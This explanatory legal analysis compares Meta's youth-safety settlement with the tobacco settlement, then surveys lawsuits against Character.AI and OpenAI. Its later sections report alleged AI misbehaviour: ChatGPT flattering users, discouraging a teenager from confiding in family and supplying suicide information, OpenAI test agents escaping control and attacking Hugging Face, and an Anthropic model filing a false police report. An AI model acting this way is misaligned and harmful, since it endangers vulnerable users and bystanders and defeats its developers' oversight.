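The tobacco companies' average yearly payment was almost seven times Meta's guaranteed one, and adjusting for inflation widens the gap. Meta's guaranteed payments average 0.6% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion per year, and the maximum would be about 0.85%. Meta may also be able to deduct part of the cost on its taxes, because the states must report at least half of the money as restitution.

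Tobacco payments rise with inflation and fall when Americans buy fewer cigarettes, and companies that sell more cigarettes pay a larger share. Meta pays the same amount however long teenagers spend on Instagram, so the payments give it no reason to reduce their use. But the states do not lose money if teenagers use Instagram less, whereas they do lose money when people stop smoking.

States have spent little of the tobacco money on reducing smoking. In fiscal year 2024 they collected about $26 billion from tobacco settlements and taxes and budgeted less than 3% of it for prevention and quitting programs, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group. States could also spend the Meta settlement money on unrelated things, because the agreement suggests uses such as crisis lines, after-school programs and phone-free schools but does not require them. Massachusetts has said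 that part of its share will go to its general budget.

The two settlements also treat competitors differently. The cigarette makers that signed worried that companies outside the agreement, free of its costs, would undercut them. The signers could reduce their payments if they lost enough market share and an outside economic firm found that the agreement was a significant cause. Gioino (2026), in *Don’t praise Meta ‘for what the court orders them to do’*, says Meta's clause works the opposite way, because it uses Meta's own money to pressure competitors.

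That contrast is only partly right. A state could protect its tobacco payments by passing and diligently enforcing a law that made companies outside the settlement put money into escrow for each cigarette they sold. Both settlements therefore gave states a financial reason to impose costs on the signers' competitors. Keller found no precedent for a company paying state officials a "bounty" to impose specific rules on its rivals. The tobacco escrow laws come close, although they required payments from the outside companies and did not regulate product design.

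### Did the states get around the First Amendment?

Judge Gonzalez Rogers said in 2023 that families could not sue over certain features, but several of Meta's concessions cover them. These concessions include default time limits, nighttime blocks, and limits on when notifications arrive. The judge could still approve the settlement because the Supreme Court held in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986) that a consent decree can go further than a court could have gone after a trial.

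In *The First Amendment Problems With Meta’s $17 Billion Deal* (2026), legal scholar Jeff Kosseff calls the settlement "jawboning," or government pressure on a company to restrict speech that the government could not restrict itself. In his clearest example, the Ninth Circuit had already blocked a California law that restricted like counts for minors, but the settlement requires Meta to hide them in California anyway. He also objects that the rules on "age inappropriate content" could keep teenagers from educational material about drugs or eating disorders, and that age checks threaten anonymity.

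Defenders of the deal reply that Meta agreed to its terms. "Private parties can do what they want," Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer for families suing social media companies, told Jackson. Zweifel-Keegan similarly argues in *A view from DC* that a voluntary deal does not face the First Amendment objections that have stopped some state laws, including Virginia's one-hour daily limit.

Kosseff answers that Meta's choice was hardly free because it faced potentially ruinous penalties. By that reasoning, almost no settlement would be a free choice, since nearly every defendant settles to avoid losing something. Meta also had good lawyers and a judge who had already ruled for it on several features.

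He argues more convincingly that Meta cannot give up its users' rights. A 16-year-old who wants to read Instagram at 1 a.m. did not sign the settlement, and Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Jackson it was unclear whether users have any legal recourse. Viscusi and Hersch's complaint that the tobacco settlement bypassed legislatures is more serious for the Meta settlement, because its rules restrict what people can read and watch.

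### Warning labels

The attorneys general had also supported a simpler remedy from the campaign against smoking, a warning label. U.S. Surgeon General Vivek Murthy called for one on social media in a June 2024 *New York Times* essay. It would say that social media is associated with significant mental health harms for adolescents.

Murthy cited research in which adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of symptoms of anxiety and depression. He argued that the country faced an emergency and could not wait for perfect information. He wrote that studies of tobacco labels show that warnings can raise awareness and change behavior, but acknowledged that a label alone would not make social media safe.

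A surgeon general cannot require a label without an act of Congress. That September, 42 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders in support. Several states have passed their own laws:

| State | Who sees the message | When it appears, under the law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado (2024) | Users under 18 | After an hour of use in a day, or between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., unless the platform provides the information another way |
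| Minnesota (2025) | All users | Each time they open the platform, until they acknowledge it or leave |
| California (2025) | Users the platform has not determined to be adults | At first use each day, after three hours, and every hour after that |
| New York (2025) | Young users of platforms with features such as infinite scroll and autoplay | At first use and periodically after that |

These laws face a First Amendment problem of their own, because they force companies to deliver the government's message. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government can generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. Other required messages are much harder to defend. NetChoice, a technology trade group, challenged Colorado's law, and in November 2025 a federal judge blocked it before it took effect.

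One federal appeals court struck down a set of graphic cigarette warnings in 2012, and another upheld a later set in 2024. Social media labels are harder to defend than cigarette warnings because researchers still disagree about the harm. A label saying that heavy use is "associated with" depression has a better chance of being upheld than one saying that social media causes it, since the association is well documented.

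The tobacco evidence also offers only limited support for warning labels on social media. In a 2016 trial, Noel Brewer and colleagues put either picture warnings or the standard text warnings on the cigarette packs of about 2,100 adult smokers for four weeks. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% in the text group. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had gone at least a week without smoking. This effect was real but modest, and it came from replacing text with pictures, whereas the state laws mostly call for text. There is little direct evidence about labels on social media, and teenagers may learn to dismiss a message they see every day.

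A federal label could also hurt the families who are suing. Congress required warnings on cigarette packs from 1966, and the industry later used them in its defense. In *Cipollone v. Liggett* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the federal labeling law blocked some failure-to-warn claims by smokers. If Congress requires a label on Instagram, Congress will have to state clearly in the law that families can still sue Meta for failing to give warnings beyond the label.

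## How are the same claims being brought against AI companies?

Families were the first to bring these claims against AI companies, and some of their lawyers had worked on the social media cases. Their suits concern chatbots, programs that write a reply to whatever a user types. Like the social media suits, they allege bad design, missing warnings and false promises of safety. The main legal difference is that the AI company's own software writes the harmful words, whereas Instagram mostly carries words written by other users.

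### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. Her lawyers came from the Social Media Victims Law Center, which also represents K.G.M., and from Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group.

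On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia was suing over defects in the app and not over ideas expressed in it. Garcia could therefore argue, for example, that the app should have confirmed users' ages. Judge Gonzalez Rogers drew a similar distinction between Instagram's features and its posts.

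Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies because people have a right to receive speech, whatever produces it. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights. But she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the replies were speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She left the question open, and a fuller record could have persuaded her that they were.

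In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. The settlement ended the chance of an appeals court ruling in Garcia's case, so although Conway's order is encouraging for later plaintiffs, no other judge has to follow it.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the California cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His parents sued ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from turning to his family, gave him information about suicide, and ran on a model that OpenAI had rushed through safety testing. Tech Justice Law and the law firm Edelson represent them.

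OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It said Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, had broken its terms of use by evading safeguards, and had been directed by the chatbot to seek help more than 100 times. It also cited Section 230. His parents say ChatGPT helped him get around the safeguards.

More suits followed, including several by adults who say that ChatGPT fed their delusions. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed about a dozen suits in California's state courts before adding four on October 14, 2026. California has combined many of these suits in Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, and the group expects the new four to join. The state used the same procedure to put California's coordinated cases against social media companies before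 one judge.

### Florida sues OpenAI

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described the state's complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer protection and privacy laws. On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Eleven days later, New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*).

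The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts. Four fall under the state's consumer protection law, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 per willful violation. The others are negligence, gross negligence, design defect, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida is also suing Altman personally on every count except misrepresentation, alleging that he pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. The private law firm Keller Postman is helping the state.

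Florida argues that ChatGPT is defective because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, its risks outweigh its benefits, and OpenAI could have built a safer version. The complaint is vague about that version, describing it mainly as a chatbot without the harmful features. OpenAI can turn off ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, much as Meta could remove the endless feed and still have Instagram. But ChatGPT's tendency to agree with people comes from its training and can't simply be turned off. Florida may need experts to show that OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT without this tendency and without making it much less useful.

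In its failure-to-warn claim, Florida says OpenAI never told users that ChatGPT might volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, or that teenagers might become addicted to it.

### The eight coordinated suits

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. The complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, and that the group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a similar suit by Texas.

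In Iowa's suit, for example, the claims closely follow those against Meta. Bernard and Hendrix found the table's children's data claim across the coordinated suits, though the states bring it under different laws.

| Claim | Against Meta | Against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety statements | Meta called its apps safe although its own research showed risks to teenagers | OpenAI calls ChatGPT safe although it gives dangerous medical advice and encourages self-harm and violence |
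| Engagement design | Infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications keep teenagers in the apps | ChatGPT flatters users and imitates feelings to win their trust and make them dependent |
| Children's data | Meta collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent | OpenAI collects children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks |

The safety claim against OpenAI differs from those against tobacco companies and Meta because Altman has publicly warned that AI could end humanity, whereas cigarette makers denied the danger of their product for decades. Florida uses Altman's warnings to show that OpenAI knew of the danger, but they also make it harder to argue that the company hid it. The states have a stronger argument when they try to show that specific assurances were false, such as OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default."

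The engagement claim is based on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The states have useful evidence of this, because OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and admitted that its replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous." It is less clear whether teenagers use ChatGPT compulsively. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it and that nearly nine in ten of them use it for purposes such as learning and building skills. These figures weaken the comparison with Instagram, but an average can hide a small group who talk to the chatbot for hours.

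OpenAI also points to ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections and parental controls introduced in August 2026. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of those protections did not work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Even if the protections work, they would help OpenAI mainly against demands for future changes, because the states can still seek penalties for earlier conduct.

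The 2023 multistate suit put most of the states before one federal judge. Ten state courts, including those in Florida and Texas, are now set to consider many of the same claims against OpenAI separately. A defeat in one case would not end the others, and OpenAI could face conflicting orders. Florida's complaint expressly disclaims any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

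### When the company's model writes the words

**Section 230** gives chatbot companies little protection because it covers only content that someone else provided. If ChatGPT tells a teenager that a dangerous combination of drugs is safe, no other user wrote that sentence. The law also treats anyone who helped create content, even "in part," as a provider of it. OpenAI can reply that its model learned from other people's writing and responds to what users type. That argument is reasonable when ChatGPT quotes a web page, but weak when it gives one person original advice, because a newspaper columnist also learns from other people's writing and is still the author of the column.

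**The First Amendment** is therefore likely to be the more important defense. Courts have long refused to treat the ideas in a book as a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit rejected their claims against its publisher. But in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers.

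Plaintiffs argue that a chatbot, unlike a book, can detect that its user is 14 and in distress, draw on what she said last week, and adjust its reply. This makes their case stronger for features that work the same way whatever the chatbot writes, such as age checks, parental alerts and memory. Sycophancy is harder to separate from speech because the flattery is in the chatbot's words. Judges may find it as difficult to classify as social media's recommendation algorithms.

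The states' deception claims largely avoid the First Amendment problem because they target what OpenAI said in selling ChatGPT, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

**Chat logs** give these plaintiffs better evidence than K.G.M. had. Her jury had to work out what years of scrolling had done to her, while jurors in a chatbot case can read what the user and the chatbot wrote and see how the conversation changed over time.

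A company's safety systems can also show what it knew. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a California suit in which a woman says OpenAI shut down her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She says a human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion." If the records support her claims, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that nobody there could have seen the danger.

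OpenAI makes that argument in another suit, over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. The argument depends heavily on the chat logs, because a person who asks general questions about guns gives a company much less notice than one who names his targets.

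Chat logs cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure helps plaintiffs show that OpenAI knew the problem was common, but many of those people were probably in crisis before they opened ChatGPT, which helps OpenAI's defense. Courts have also traditionally been reluctant to blame one person for another's suicide. But the families may only have to show that the chatbot was a substantial factor in the harm, the standard K.G.M. met, and a transcript in which it discourages a teenager from telling his parents would be strong evidence of that.

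### Claims about autonomous agents

The newest claims concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own instead of only answering questions. These claims have no counterpart in the social media cases. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following month, 15 states demanded that OpenAI stop the tests behind the attack until it could show they were under control, according to the Iowa Attorney General. Iowa's October lawsuit includes a separate count on agent testing.

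On November 16, California filed its own lawsuit centered on the incident. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company days later. The state says OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models it was testing and had missed signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

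The suit still relies on the kinds of claims used against social media companies. California alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring that it failed to provide. The state also alleges that the testing is a public nuisance.

These claims avoid two of the hardest problems in the chatbot cases. Breaking into a computer network is not speech in any ordinary sense, so the First Amendment should matter much less. The victims were also bystanders who never used the product, so OpenAI cannot blame the harm on their earlier illness or misuse of the product.

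The size of the penalties depends on how a court counts violations. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that the agents took about 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face. The penalty per defendant would be $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, or $44 million if it counted every hostile action. It could be far higher if the court counted each Californian misled by OpenAI's statements.

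### Can a judge stop a company from developing AI?

Some plaintiffs want courts to halt the development of new models. In September 2026, Florida asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing what the state called a "reckless, unacceptably risky product" without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state also wants the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors.

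Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together on November 12. According to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), the suit targets advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents that include an Anthropic model's false report to the Philadelphia police. One of the lawyers is Matthew Platkin, who joined the 2023 multistate suit against Meta when he was New Jersey's attorney general. California law requires private groups bringing such a suit to show that they lost money or property, but does not require this of the state.

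The law gives judges some room to grant these requests. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court issue whatever orders are necessary to prevent unlawful or unfair business practices. Nuisance law can also apply to dangerous products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held that companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous had to help pay for removing it.

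But an order to stop developing models would go well beyond these examples. The lead paint companies had to pay to clean up a hazard already in people's houses. OpenAI's future models have not harmed anyone, so the state would have to prove that they are likely to cause serious harm. In New Mexico, Judge Biedscheid refused to make Meta pay for harms that did not yet exist.

Florida also faces an unfavorable precedent in its own courts. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), a state appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's nuisance suit against gun makers, partly because the county wanted a judge to order safer gun designs. The court saw this as an attempt to regulate an industry through the courts after the legislature had declined to do so. OpenAI could make the same argument against Florida's request.

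The order would also be hard to write and to limit to one state. An injunction has to specify what a company may not do, and "third-party approved" guardrails doesn't specify who would approve them or by what standard. A test such as "aligned with human values" would be even vaguer. Biedscheid could limit his order to Meta users in New Mexico, but an order on how OpenAI develops its models could not be limited to Florida, so a state judge would in effect be setting policy for the whole country.

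A judge is much more likely to grant a narrower order, which could require OpenAI to isolate its test environments, monitor its agents continuously and report escapes to the state. OpenAI has told the public that it already takes the first two precautions, so the order would mostly require what the company says it does. If OpenAI argues that the danger has passed, California can cite the dozens of other incidents it alleges besides the July attack.

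### Does federal law block the state suits?

No federal statute expressly blocks these suits as of December 2026. Congress came closest to passing one in 2025, when the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. Even the House version exempted general laws that treat AI like other products, and most of the consumer protection, negligence and nuisance claims against OpenAI rest on such laws. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose another attempt at a ban, according to Bloomberg Government.

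President Trump issued an executive order that December telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and this one mainly targeted statutes written for AI. It also proposed a national law that would leave state child safety protections in place.

The children's data claims face a more specific risk because COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, bars states from imposing liability that is inconsistent with it. But the Ninth Circuit held in *Jones v. Google* (2023) that state claims based on the same conduct COPPA forbids can go ahead. Florida wrote its claim to fit that reasoning by alleging that OpenAI's violations of COPPA are also unfair practices under state law.

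Congress could also strengthen the suits by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would define AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. State attorneys general could also sue under it, and states could keep stronger protections. The bill would resolve in the plaintiffs' favor whether a chatbot is a product, a question Conway answered only in part. Courts would still have to decide whether a chatbot's words are protected speech, because Congress cannot override the First Amendment.
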